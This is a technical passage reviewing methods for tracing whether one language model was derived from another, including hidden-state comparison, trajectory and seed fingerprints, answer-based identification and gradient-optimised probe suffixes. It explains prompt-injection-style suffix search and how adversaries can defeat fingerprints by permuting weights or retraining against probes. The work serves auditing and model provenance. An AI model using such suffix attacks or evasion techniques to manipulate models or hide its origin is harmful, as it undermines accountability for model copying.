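To find out where the rest of the similarity comes from, Tang and colleagues compared the seven base models with each other: Falcon3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-1.7B. None was made from another's weights, yet debiased CKA was between 0.61 and 0.80 for every pair, with an average of 0.69. The highest score, 0.798, was between the two Qwen2.5 models, which come from the same developer and probably had similar training data. But Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies, scored 0.774, so a shared developer can't be the whole explanation.

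All seven models are transformers, so their architecture might explain the similarity. To check, the researchers replaced each model's weights with random ones. Most pairs then scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average was 0.46. Training therefore raised the similarity by about 0.23.

The 0.46 is surprising because these networks had learned nothing and the score was already debiased. It is probably this high because both networks in a pair were given the same text. In any transformer, trained or not, prompts that share most of their words tend to end up close together, and a prompt much longer or shorter than the rest tends to end up far from them. CKA counts this shared pattern as agreement. If so, part of the score reflects the probes rather than the models, which would also help explain why the choice of dataset matters so much.

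Tang and colleagues attribute the increase from training to convergence, the idea that separately trained models come to represent things in similar ways. The best-known version is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks grow, their hidden states become more alike, even between image models and text models, because they all learn the statistics of the same world. The argument is easy to believe for language models because developers train them all to predict the next token on overlapping collections of web text. A model that does this well has to treat paraphrases as similar and contradictions as different.

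The evidence for convergence in general is weaker than it first seemed, partly because of the same bias. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) measured how much similarity arises by chance. They kept one model's hidden states in order, repeatedly shuffled the other's so that the rows no longer lined up by input, and recomputed the similarity each time. They then counted only similarity above the chance level. After this calibration, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. The same inputs were still near each other in different models, but the distances between them did not match.

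This finding doesn't contradict the high scores for the seven language models. Gröger and colleagues mainly asked whether image and text models grow more alike as they get larger. Two text models can be similar without any such trend, and debiasing had already removed the chance component from the seven models' scores. But the finding does mean that "convergence" is more a label for the observed similarity than a tested explanation of it. Nobody has yet shown how much of the similarity comes from shared training data, from the shared objective and from the probes.

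Shuffling also doesn't provide the baseline that an origin test needs. It shows how high two models would score if they had no relationship, but any two competent language models are related in that both represent the meaning of the probes. A suspect could score higher than every shuffled comparison and still have been trained independently. Switching from CKA to a measure of shared neighbours wouldn't help, because Gröger and colleagues found that independent models have neighbourhoods in common. Such measures do have a chance level that doesn't depend on width. With 200 probes and the ten nearest neighbours of each, two unrelated sets of points overlap by about 5%.

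### Replications that disagree

The largest replication so far, by Tang and colleagues, compared 14 source models with 56 candidates from the same seven families. Excluding comparisons of a model with itself left 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. They classified a pair as related if it scored at least 0.5.

| Method | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Unrelated pairs correctly cleared |
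|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 0% |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 28.6% |

All three methods identified every related pair, but REEF also labelled every unrelated pair as related. The researchers had an interest in these results because they were promoting their own new method, which compares how hidden states change from layer to layer. The figure for CREF is harder to discount, because Tang was also the lead author of CREF and is unlikely to have implemented it badly.

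*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) used REEF to compare the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B with those of a fine-tuned copy, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, and the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B. The three heatmaps of layer-by-layer similarity looked nearly the same. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the safetensors file format, which they said REEF could not process reliably. This explanation is doubtful. By their own description, a safetensors file lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights and then stores the numbers. Once a program has loaded the weights correctly, the hidden states don't depend on the file's layout. High similarity between independent models would also explain the heatmaps, though three comparisons are limited evidence.

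Other groups have found much lower scores. *FNF* (2026) reports CKA of 0.37 and 0.42 between Llama-2-7B-chat and two models with the same architecture that other developers had trained from scratch. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who developed AttnDiff, ran a version of REEF on 33 models unrelated to Llama-2-7B. None of them reached 0.5, a threshold that every unrelated model reached in another group's tests. *SELF* (2025) reports results in between. It compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models on five datasets, and the scores varied widely, with a peak of 0.68 on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

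Neither the choice of layer nor the choice of token accounts for the conflict. Layer 18 falls at different relative depths in models with different numbers of layers, so comparing it across families is somewhat arbitrary. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues found low scores for unrelated models whether or not the layers matched. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also got low scores when they averaged over all layers, and they used the last token, as Tang and colleagues did.

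Differences in code or settings affect the results for some models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested REEF on models derived from Llama-2-7B, and Tang and colleagues replicated the test, nominally with the same layer, dataset and number of samples. Their scores agree to within 0.003 for six fine-tuned models but can differ widely for pruned ones. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B scored 0.97 in the original and 0.57 in the replication, and a version fine-tuned on chat data scored 0.97 and 0.42. Since the models were the same, the procedures must have differed, perhaps in the token used, the wording of the prompts or the way the code numbers layers.

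Some of the apparent support for the original scores may also not be independent. The REEF scores that Zhang, Xu and colleagues list for fine-tuned and pruned models match the original ones to four decimal places, despite the different treatment of layers. This suggests that they copied those scores. Their scores for most of the unrelated models must have come from elsewhere, because the original experiments didn't include those models.

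The choice of source model may matter more than any of these settings:

| Test of CKA on hidden states | Source model | Scores of unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0.22 on average at layer 18 |
| *FNF* | Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | All below 0.5 |
| *SELF* | Llama-2-7B | Up to 0.68, depending on the probes |
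| Wu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | Close to those of a fine-tuned copy |
| Tang and colleagues | 14 models, none from Llama 2 | 0.73 on average, none below 0.5 |

Every low score in the table involves Llama 2, a model from 2023. Newer models may resemble one another more because their developers use larger and more similar training sets. But the suspect's age can't be the only factor, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that several unrelated models from the newer Qwen2.5 family also scored below 0.5 against Llama-2-7B. Llama 2's hidden states for TruthfulQA questions may be arranged in an unusual way, in which case four groups have mistaken a peculiarity of one model for a property of the method. Comparing Llama-2-7B with the seven newer families using the same code would settle much of this, but Tang and colleagues report testing it only against its own derivatives.

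AttnDiff's results have the same pattern. In the replication, its scores for models derived from Llama-2-7B are within about 0.005 of the original ones, so the new code appears sound. But unrelated models averaged 0.75, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues found 0.16 in a smaller comparison. Tang and colleagues used different source models and wrote their own 60 pairs of prompts. If some of those pairs changed attention a lot in every model and others only a little, that contrast alone would raise CKA. The number of probes also matters. In the original experiments, unrelated models looked misleadingly similar with 15 pairs or fewer, as the calculation for random data suggests they would.

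### Thresholds and rankings

Defenders of REEF can reply that 0.5 was a poor threshold and that the method still ranks models in roughly the right order. Suppose every independent model scored 0.75 and every derived one 0.90. A threshold of 0.5 would falsely match every independent model, while one of 0.8 would make no errors. The AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, would be 1. The choice of 0.5 also had little justification, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues used it as a boundary between colours in a table of results and did not derive it from a measured rate of false matches.

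*Beyond QA Matching* provides evidence that similar hidden states can help identify a model's parent. Its benchmark includes 22 models with a documented parent and a list of 19 possible parents. REEF, which compares hidden states, ranked the true parent first for 15 of the 22 models and in the top three for 21. Random guessing would rank it first for about one. REEF's AUC for telling true parents from models in other families was 0.968. These results make REEF useful for drawing up a shortlist, but a ranking always puts some model first, even when the suspect model is original and has no parent on the list. To accuse someone of copying, an auditor also needs to know how high a similarity score must be to indicate a shared origin.

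An auditor could establish a baseline by scoring the source model against many models whose separate training is well documented, then seeing where the suspect's score falls among them. The probes, layer, token and code must be the same in every comparison. The baseline then includes any similarity that comes from convergence, the probes or finite-sample bias, so none of it counts against the suspect. Fixing the probes and layers beforehand also prevents an accuser from trying several datasets or layers and reporting the most incriminating score. Gröger and colleagues show that taking the best match over all pairs of layers inflates the score, and two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs.

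Finding enough independent models for the baseline is difficult. An original suspect that is otherwise comparable to the baseline models has a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring all 99 models in a baseline of that size. The large replication has seven families, so each source has only six others for comparison, and an original suspect would outscore all six about one time in seven. The 48 unrelated candidates in those six families don't count as 48 independent models, because members of a family share weights and tend to score alike. The baseline models should also resemble the suspect in age, size and language, because a threshold set on models from 2023 could produce false matches for many from 2026.

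Even a well-chosen threshold can't separate related models from unrelated ones when their scores overlap. In the test of 14 models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version after debiasing, and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated. Any threshold low enough to include the first pair would also include the second.

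## Forward tests based on layer-by-layer change and initialization

Independent models can have very similar hidden states, so some researchers have looked for signals that depend more closely on ancestry. TrFP (trajectory fingerprinting) records how much each layer changes a hidden state. SeedPrints tests for traces of the random weights that a model had before training.

### The three measurements in TrFP

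Tang and colleagues proposed TrFP in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, after showing the defects of CKA. They reason that two models can reach similar hidden states through different sequences of layer updates. Each layer's weights determine the update it adds to the hidden state. A fine-tuned copy starts with the source's weights, whereas an independent model learns its own, even if it ends up arranging the probes in much the same way.

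For each probe, the auditor records the hidden state of the last token before the first layer, h₀, and after each later layer, h₁, h₂ and so on. The auditor then computes three numbers for each layer, where ‖v‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries):

ρₖ = ‖hₖ₊₁ − hₖ‖ / ‖hₖ‖

δₖ = ρₖ − ρₖ₋₁, with δ₀ = 0

eₖ = ‖hₖ₊₁ − h₀‖

The relative update ρ is the size of a layer's change to the hidden state, relative to the state it received. δ is the difference between ρ and the previous layer's ρ, and e is the total distance from the starting point. Suppose a two-layer network moves a hidden state from (3, 4) to (3, 8) and then to (6, 8).

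| Layer | Change | ρ | δ | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 4) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0 | 4 |
| Second | (3, 0) | 3/8.54 = 0.35 | −0.45 | 5 |

The total displacement is 5, not 4 + 3 = 7, because the two changes point in different directions.

Swapping the two hidden units turns the path into (4, 3), (8, 3), (8, 6). The changes become (4, 0) and (0, 3), and every number in the table stays the same, because the length of a vector doesn't depend on the order of its entries. Reordering the units inside an attention or feed-forward layer doesn't even change the hidden states between layers. In Tang and colleagues' 16-bit permutation test, the altered copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.9968 against the originals.

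### From measurements to a score

The raw numbers would make a poor fingerprint. e can be far larger than ρ and would dominate any comparison, and some layers may make large changes for every input in every model. The auditor therefore standardizes each number:

standardized value = (value − average for that layer over all probes) / σ

σ is the typical deviation from those averages (the root mean square) over all layers and probes in the model. ρ, δ and e each have their own σ. If the second layer's averages were 0.30, −0.40 and 4, and the three values of σ were 0.05, 0.10 and 2, the triple (0.35, −0.45, 5) would become (1, −0.5, 0.5). Dividing by σ also cancels any uniform rescaling of the hidden states, which would multiply e but not ρ or δ.

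Subtracting the average removes the strength of a layer's typical update, so the fingerprint records only which probes the layer changes more or less than usual. For Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers and 200 probes, the fingerprint has 32 × 200 × 3 = 19,200 numbers, which take up about 77,000 bytes.

When the models have different depths, the auditor compares as many positions as the shallower model has layers, spaced evenly through both models. If the models have L and L′ layers and M is the smaller number, position k corresponds to layer k(L − 1)/(M − 1) in the first and k(L′ − 1)/(M − 1) in the second, rounded to whole numbers. For example, layers 0, 1 and 2 of a three-layer model line up with layers 0, 2 and 4 of a five-layer model.

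Finally, the auditor takes the cosine similarity between the two models' triples for each probe at each position and averages the results into a score between −1 and 1. Cosine similarity ignores the triples' magnitude, so (1, −0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1, 1) have a similarity of 1. Every probe therefore counts equally, including those so close to average that their triples are mostly noise.

### Results on 56 models

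Tang and colleagues ran TrFP on the same 14 source models and 56 candidates they had used to test REEF. The average score was 0.887 for the 98 related pairs and 0.248 for the 672 unrelated ones. At a threshold of 0.5, TrFP made no errors, whereas REEF had classified every unrelated pair as related. TrFP also separated the Qwen2.5-7B family from the Qwen2.5-14B family, even though their base models had the most similar hidden states of any unrelated pair in the earlier comparison.

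The average of 0.248 is well above the value of roughly zero expected from unrelated standardized scores. To some extent, the same probes apparently produce large updates in independent models, perhaps because of the probes' length or last word.

HuRef's comparison of weights averaged 0.933 for related pairs and 0.003 for unrelated ones, but it missed six related pairs at the same threshold. Because unrelated pairs scored so close to zero, a lower threshold might have caught some of those six without adding false matches, so the misses aren't good evidence that TrFP is more accurate. TrFP has a clearer advantage on heavily retrained models. Llemma, which is Code Llama trained further on mathematics, scored 0.9995 against Llama-2-7B with TrFP and only 0.016 with HuRef.

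To see which measurements matter, Tang and colleagues repeated the main test with every combination of the three.

| Measurements used | Related pairs missed, of 98 | Unrelated pairs matched, of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 2 | 0 |
| δ | 7 | 0 |
| e | 4 | 46 |
| ρ and δ | 2 | 0 |
| ρ and e | 0 | 0 |
| δ and e | 1 | 0 |
| ρ, δ and e | 0 | 0 |

ρ and e were enough to avoid errors. Adding δ widened the margin, raising the average score from 0.84 to 0.88 for quantized models and from 0.77 to 0.81 for merged ones. The rows with a single measurement make it look weaker than it may be. The cosine similarity of two single numbers is 1 if they have the same sign and −1 otherwise, so those tests discarded everything except whether a probe was above or below average.

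The choice of probes seems to matter less than it does for REEF. Tang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-14B with its instruction-tuned version and with models from the other six families, using five datasets covering toxicity, privacy, factual accuracy, bias and safety. The instruction-tuned version scored well above the others on all five. Scores fluctuated with 10 to 20 probes and settled by 100 to 200. However, this check used only one source model.

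A more important open question is whether the main test shows that TrFP detects shared origin or only similarities in architecture and tokenizer. The test's 672 unrelated pairs come from only seven families, which form 21 different pairings. Models within a family generally share an architecture and a tokenizer, while models from different families often share neither, so a method that detected only differences in depth or in how the tokenizer splits the probes might also have done well. A stricter test would compare Llama-2-7B with OpenLLaMA-7B or Amber, which share only its architecture, but the 56 models include no such pair. Other teams also need to test TrFP on models that its developers did not choose, as the replications of REEF and AttnDiff showed.

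### Groups of neurons active together

*FNF* (for "functional network fingerprint") does include OpenLLaMA and Amber. The method borrows a technique from brain imaging called independent component analysis, which finds groups of units whose activity rises and falls together. The auditor runs each model on ten passages from Wikipedia, finds 64 groups in one layer's output, and averages the activity of each group's main neurons at every token, which gives each group a curve along the text. The auditor then computes the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, averages each correlation over the ten passages, and takes the highest of the 4,096 results as the score. Permutation has almost no effect, because the auditor finds the groups separately in each model.

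Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.95 against its base model but only 0.30 against Amber and 0.21 against OpenLLaMA. Both lower scores fall below the paper's threshold of 0.5, so a shared architecture was not enough for a match. SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage built by adding layers to Mistral-7B's weights, scored only 0.57 against Mistral-7B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored nearly as high, 0.54, against the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The paper counts the two Qwen models as relatives because they belong to one series, but if their developer trained them separately, that score is a false match.

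### Preferences that exist before training

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a still harder comparison, between models with the same architecture and the same training data in the same order. Such models can differ only in their starting weights, which are random numbers that a program generates from a single number called the seed. The paper investigates whether these starting weights leave a mark that survives training.

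A language model can favour particular tokens even before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained networks 10,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token scored highest. In a GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion parameters, one token came first for 6% of the 1,024-token sequences. With a different seed, another token came first for 10% of them. If all of the roughly 50,000 tokens were equally likely to come first, each would do so about 0.002% of the time.

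Li and colleagues traced this preference to the feed-forward layers, which multiply the hidden state by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiply the result by a second matrix. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Before ReLU, entries are equally likely to be negative or positive, so two unrelated inputs give vectors roughly at right angles. After ReLU, no entry is negative, so the angle between the vectors is smaller.

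The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. If an entry has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its mean after ReLU is 1/√(2π) and its mean square is 1/2. For two independent inputs, the expected product of matching entries is the square of the mean, 1/(2π). The cosine similarity between the vectors is therefore about

(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

A symmetric function such as tanh has a mean of zero, which makes the similarity zero. When the mean is not zero, the layer's second matrix maps this shared offset to a particular direction in the hidden state. That matrix is random, so the direction depends on the seed.

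Attention strengthens the effect. An untrained attention layer roughly averages the tokens before it, which preserves what their vectors have in common and cancels much of the rest. In a simplified network with one ReLU layer followed by an average over T tokens, the similarity between unrelated sequences is T/(T + π − 1), or 0.98 for 128 tokens. In a more realistic 12-layer network, Li and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.25 without attention and almost zero with attention alone. The output layer favours the token whose output vector lies closest to the common direction. That token was the most frequent top prediction in 76% of 100 untrained networks.

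This explanation fits GPT-2 better than Llama. In a small Llama-style network, the most frequent token came first only six to nine times in 10,000. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, chance alone would typically produce a maximum of four or five. Llama's feed-forward layers multiply each activated value by a second random value that is as often negative as positive, which probably cancels most of the common lean. SeedPrints can still work on such models because it measures how each output varies from one input to the next, which doesn't require one token to dominate.

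### The statistical test in SeedPrints

The auditor feeds both models the same sequences of random vectors in place of token embeddings. Neither model can have seen this input in training. The vectors also have no meaning, which should reduce the similarity that arises when independent models learn to represent the same language.

For each input, the auditor records either the scores for all possible next tokens or the final hidden state. Each entry is a dimension. The auditor averages each dimension over all inputs, lists the dimensions with the lowest averages in each model, and keeps those on both lists. If the auditor lists 100 of 768 dimensions for each of two unrelated models, about 13 will match by chance. Tong and colleagues chose the lowest dimensions because they expected low scores to be more stable, since training mostly raises the scores of correct tokens and lowers the others.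 Li and colleagues used the highest dimensions instead.

Next, the auditor checks whether the two models' values on the shared dimensions vary together across inputs. In the original version, a softmax first converts each input's values on those dimensions into positive shares that add up to 1. For each dimension, the auditor then computes Kendall's tau, a correlation based only on order. Tau is the number of input pairs where the models agree on which input gives the higher value, minus the number where they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose three inputs give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one model and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 in the other. The models agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

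The result is one correlation per shared dimension. As a baseline for unrelated models, the auditor computes the same correlations for two tables of independent random numbers. A standard significance test then gives a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would show correlations at least this much higher than the random ones. Tong and colleagues declare a shared origin when the p-value is below 0.01.

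The test has to combine many dimensions because the signal in each is tiny. Tong and colleagues found rank correlations of only about 0.006 between a model's token probabilities before and after training. With 10,000 inputs, Kendall's tau for two unrelated lists typically differs from zero by about 0.007, so a correlation of 0.006 in one dimension would be indistinguishable from chance. Averaging over 100 independent dimensions would shrink the chance variation to about 0.0007, and 0.006 would stand out. But the dimensions come from the same computation and are unlikely to be fully independent, so the p-values may be too small.

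### Results from initialization to fine-tuning

Tong and colleagues trained 12-layer Llama-style models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens of web text. Every trained model matched its own starting weights. The p-values ranged from about 0.003 down to 10⁻⁹ or less for hidden states, and from 0.001 to 0.007 for next-token scores. Models with different seeds did not match, even when they were trained on the same data in the same order. The method also linked intermediate checkpoints to later versions of the same model. Qwen-style models gave similar results.

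*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) provides some independent support for a lasting effect of the seed. It reports that a different random seed alone can make models trained on identical data distinguishable by the text they generate. It does not show that an auditor can trace this difference through later training.

The rate of false matches is less certain. Li and colleagues compared about 2,500 pairs of networks with different seeds and found correlations centred on zero, as the test assumes. But those networks were untrained, whereas an auditor compares trained models, which may have learned to respond to odd inputs in similar ways. The results for hidden states show a slight sign of this. Across the Llama-style and Qwen-style models, Tong and colleagues made eight comparisons between a trained model and the starting weights from another seed.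 Three of the eight p-values from the t-test, one of their two significance tests, were below 0.04, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. None fell below 0.01, so the method made no errors, but the margin was narrower than the typical p-value suggests.

Tong and colleagues also continued training one model on either children's stories or computer code. As a decoy, they gave the same extra training to a model from another seed. SeedPrints identified the true descendant each time. With the Llama-style models, REEF scored the decoy trained on code slightly higher than the true descendant, 0.580 against 0.557. Tong and colleagues report that all four competing methods failed on code, but this depends on their threshold of 0.8. HuRef still ranked the true descendant above the decoy, 0.123 against 0.026. With the Qwen-style models, HuRef scored the true descendant 0.976 and made no error.

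For models derived from Llama-2-7B, the evidence weakened as the amount of further training increased. The p-value was 10⁻⁹⁶ for Vicuna (370 million tokens), 0.0005 for Meditron (48 billion) and 0.002 for Code Llama (500 billion). All three are significant at the 0.01 level. However, an auditor who compared a suspect model with 150 base models would need a threshold of about 0.00007 to keep the overall risk of a false match near 1%, and would miss Meditron and Code Llama.

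On 58 models from the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, SeedPrints had an AUC of 0.992, compared with 0.994 for HuRef and 0.914 for REEF. It offers no measurable gain over comparing weights when the suspect is an ordinary fine-tuned, merged or quantized copy, but it can link a model to its earliest checkpoints, where the other methods failed. In the conference version of *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the biases are "weak in magnitude" but report that they remain detectable throughout training. Another version of the abstract reports that the method also worked on large-scale pretraining runs. Since the signal comes from the starting weights, two models trained separately from the same seed could match even though neither is a copy of the other.

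Unlike TrFP, SeedPrints is vulnerable to an adversary who permutes the hidden units, because it compares final hidden states by matching dimensions by position. Comparing next-token scores instead would not solve the problem, because the random input vectors also have a fixed order of coordinates, and the permuted copy would respond to them as if they were different inputs. Tong and colleagues tested six kinds of alteration, but not permutation. An auditor might undo the permutation by matching the columns of the two models' embedding tables, but that would already be a comparison of weights. A change in width is harder to handle, since a model with 2,048 hidden units cannot accept random vectors made for one with 4,096.

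## Probing a model when only its answers are visible

TrFP and SeedPrints require access to the suspect model's internals. With only black-box access, as with the first Quasar, an auditor has to rely on the model's answers. These depend on the weights, but also on settings the owner can change at any time, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token.

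Researchers have designed tests of answers for three different purposes, and the correct result for a given suspect depends on the purpose.

| Question | Source with a new system prompt | Fine-tuned copy of the source | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model on a list is this? | The source | The copy, if listed | The independent model, if listed |
| Does the service deliver exactly the source, as advertised? | No | No | No |
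| Does the model descend from the source? | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the last question is about origin, but researchers often answer it with tests designed for the first two. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes untargeted tests, which put the same questions to every model, from targeted tests, which use questions crafted to identify one model.

### Recognizing a model by its answers

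The best-known untargeted test is LLMmap, which helps security testers identify the model inside an application. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently but that any one model answers consistently, whatever its settings. They started with about 50 candidates and used a search procedure to choose eight that work well together.

An investigator can ask the model who created it, but the answer is often false. For example, Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3. Pasquini and colleagues attribute such mistakes to training on text generated by other companies' models. A false answer can still help identify a model that gives it consistently. The investigator can also send harmful requests, because the wording of refusals differs between models and system prompts rarely change it. Other options are to mix languages in a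 question or ask about the model's training data.

LLMmap compares the answers using a small neural network. A separate embedding model first turns each question and each answer into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The network combines the eight question–answer pairs into one vector of 384 numbers. Pasquini and colleagues trained one version to identify which of 42 known models produced the answers. They trained another to give nearby vectors to two sets of answers from the same model and distant vectors to sets from different models. The second version reports the stored model with the nearest vector, so users can add models without retraining.

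The first version identified the right model 95.3% of the time in tests with system prompts and other settings it had not been trained on. The second was right 91% of the time, or 81.2% when the model was left out of its training and added to the database afterwards.

LLMmap made the most errors on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it identified only about 85% of the time. It mainly confused this model with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tuned version of it. This is an error for a tool that names exact models, but a test of descent should match the two. LLMmap's training discourages such matches because it treats a model and its fine-tuned copy as different models whose vectors should be far apart. This may be why LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 of 22 models in *Beyond QA Matching*, compared with 15 for REEF.

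For other purposes, LLMmap isn't sensitive enough to changes. Richardeau and colleagues wanted regulators to be able to check that a deployed model and its settings match what they audited. They found that LLMmap generally identified versions with the safety training removed as the originals. Their method, FLIPS, prompts a model to write random sequences made from two words and measures how the sequences depart from true randomness. With 32 queries, it identified the correct combination of model and settings out of 237 in 77% of cases. LLMmap, retrained for the task, reached at most 33%. But FLIPS's sensitivity to settings, though useful to a regulator, would be a drawback in a test of descent, which should ignore them.

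### Checking for a swapped model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, address the second question, whether a service delivers the model it advertises. The auditor collects many answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test measures the difference between the sets with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

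MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 · average k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are different answers from the trusted copy, q and q′ are different answers from the service, and k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The auditor compares only answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

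Suppose the trusted copy answers "red car" and "red bus", while the service answers "blue van" and "blue bus". The two answers in each set share one word, so the first two averages are 1. Only one of the four cross-set pairs shares a word ("bus"), so the last average is 0.25 and the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.5. To find out whether a value is unusually high, the auditor can compare it with the values obtained by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two sets.

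With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, or about three times in four for a typical change. Gao and colleagues also checked 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights.

The method is too sensitive to establish descent, because a fine-tuned copy fails the equality test just as an independent model does. It detected light fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

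The size of the MMD doesn't reliably show whether two models share an origin. Models from one family usually gave similar answers, but one company's Llama-3-8B service was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The service's answers varied less than those from Meta's weights, so different sampling settings could explain at least part of the distance.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used both LLMmap and the equality test to investigate unofficial resellers of model access. The two methods broadly agreed, and both found discrepancies in one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini. According to the paper, passing the test covers only the sampled answers and does not prove that the reseller is honest.

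### Probes built with the source's gradients

In a targeted test, the auditor searches for a prompt that makes the source give an answer other models would be unlikely to give. An early example, *TRAP* (2024), asks for a random number and adds a suffix of apparently meaningless text that makes the source choose a number the auditor picked in advance, such as 314. If other models chose uniformly among the 1,000 three-digit strings, each would answer 314 0.1% of the time. But language models are poor at choosing randomly, so the real rate of chance matches can be much higher.

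The auditor finds the suffix with an automated search called greedy coordinate gradient. The search starts with placeholder text and a loss that is low when the source gives the desired answer. It computes gradients, which describe how the loss would change as each suffix token changes, and uses them to shortlist replacement tokens. It then runs the source with each shortlisted replacement, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats.

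TRAP is a forward method that uses the source model's gradients only to find the suffix. The auditor then sends the finished prompt to the suspect and bases the verdict on its answer. TRAP therefore requires only answers from the suspect, but it does require the source's weights, which its developer has and anyone can download if the model is open-weight. In a backward method, the auditor would compare gradients of the suspect itself, either computed from its weights or estimated from its answers.

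A single fixed answer is fragile, because fine-tuning can easily change it. LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, uses many small preferences instead. Prompt injection means using crafted text to make a model do something other than its normal task. Each LLMPrint prompt asks for a random word, followed by a 20-token suffix optimized to make the source nearly undecided between two particular words, such as "cat" and "dog". The search minimizes

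loss = −log σ(m) + α|m| + β · max(0, log Σ exp(zₖ) − z⁺)

where z⁺ is the source's score for the first word, m is that score minus the score for the second word, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The sum covers every other token in the vocabulary. The first term favours the first word, the second penalizes a large gap between the two, and the third keeps other tokens from crowding them out.

Hu and colleagues set α to 0.5. The first two terms then add up to 0.69 at m = 0, 0.81 at m = 1 and 1.81 at m = −1, so they push the search towards an exact tie. In practice the source still leans slightly one way or the other, and the auditor records which. An independent model is unlikely to reproduce the direction of such a slight lean, because it is largely accidental. But fine-tuning can also reverse it, so the method needs many prompts.

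The fingerprint consists of 300 preferences. To read them from a suspect model that returns only text, the auditor sends each prompt 100 times, 30,000 queries in total, and records which of the two words comes first more often. The score is the share of preferences that match the source's. The threshold is the average score of 13 independent models plus 1.64 standard deviations, which would give a 5% false-match rate if such scores followed a normal distribution.

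Hu and colleagues tested five source models and about 700 fine-tuned or quantized models. Using only the models' answers, LLMPrint identified 81% to 98% of derived models, depending on the source and the type of alteration, with false-match rates of at most 1.5%. It also identified 64 of 70 models made by merging Llama-3-8B with others. The derived models it missed had often lost much of their general ability. Building a fingerprint for Llama-3-8B took about 60 hours on one graphics card, and checking a suspect model took 28 minutes.

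On average, derived models disagreed with the source on 40% of preferences and independent models on 86%, well above the 50% expected from random choices. The rule for ties may contribute to this. If neither word appears in any of the 100 answers, the method records a preference for the first word. An unrelated model may rarely produce either word, which would make it disagree with the source wherever the source prefers the second. This would also help explain why false matches rose to 9.3% when Hu and colleagues doubled the number of queries per prompt, since more queries mean fewer ties. If so, part of the separation comes from whether a model produces the two words, rather than which one it prefers.

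LLMPrint also depends on secrecy. Adversaries who knew the prompts and word pairs could fine-tune copies to reverse the preferences, and LLMPrint detected none of these copies. Adversaries who knew the method, its settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs, reduced detection to 17% by training against prompts they generated themselves. Those who had only a general idea of the method reduced it only to 97%.

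### Inherited mistakes

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for inherited decisions instead of inherited wording. An image classifier with a fixed set of labels divides all possible images into decision regions, one for each label. Copies of the classifier tend to inherit the fine details of the boundaries between these regions. A language model has no fixed labels, but a multiple-choice question gives it four options. The questions for which it picks a given option form an "induced decision region".

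Correct answers are poor evidence that one model descends from another, because all good models give them. Stemma therefore uses the source model's mistakes as evidence instead. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars work out which texts were copied from which by comparing inherited variants.

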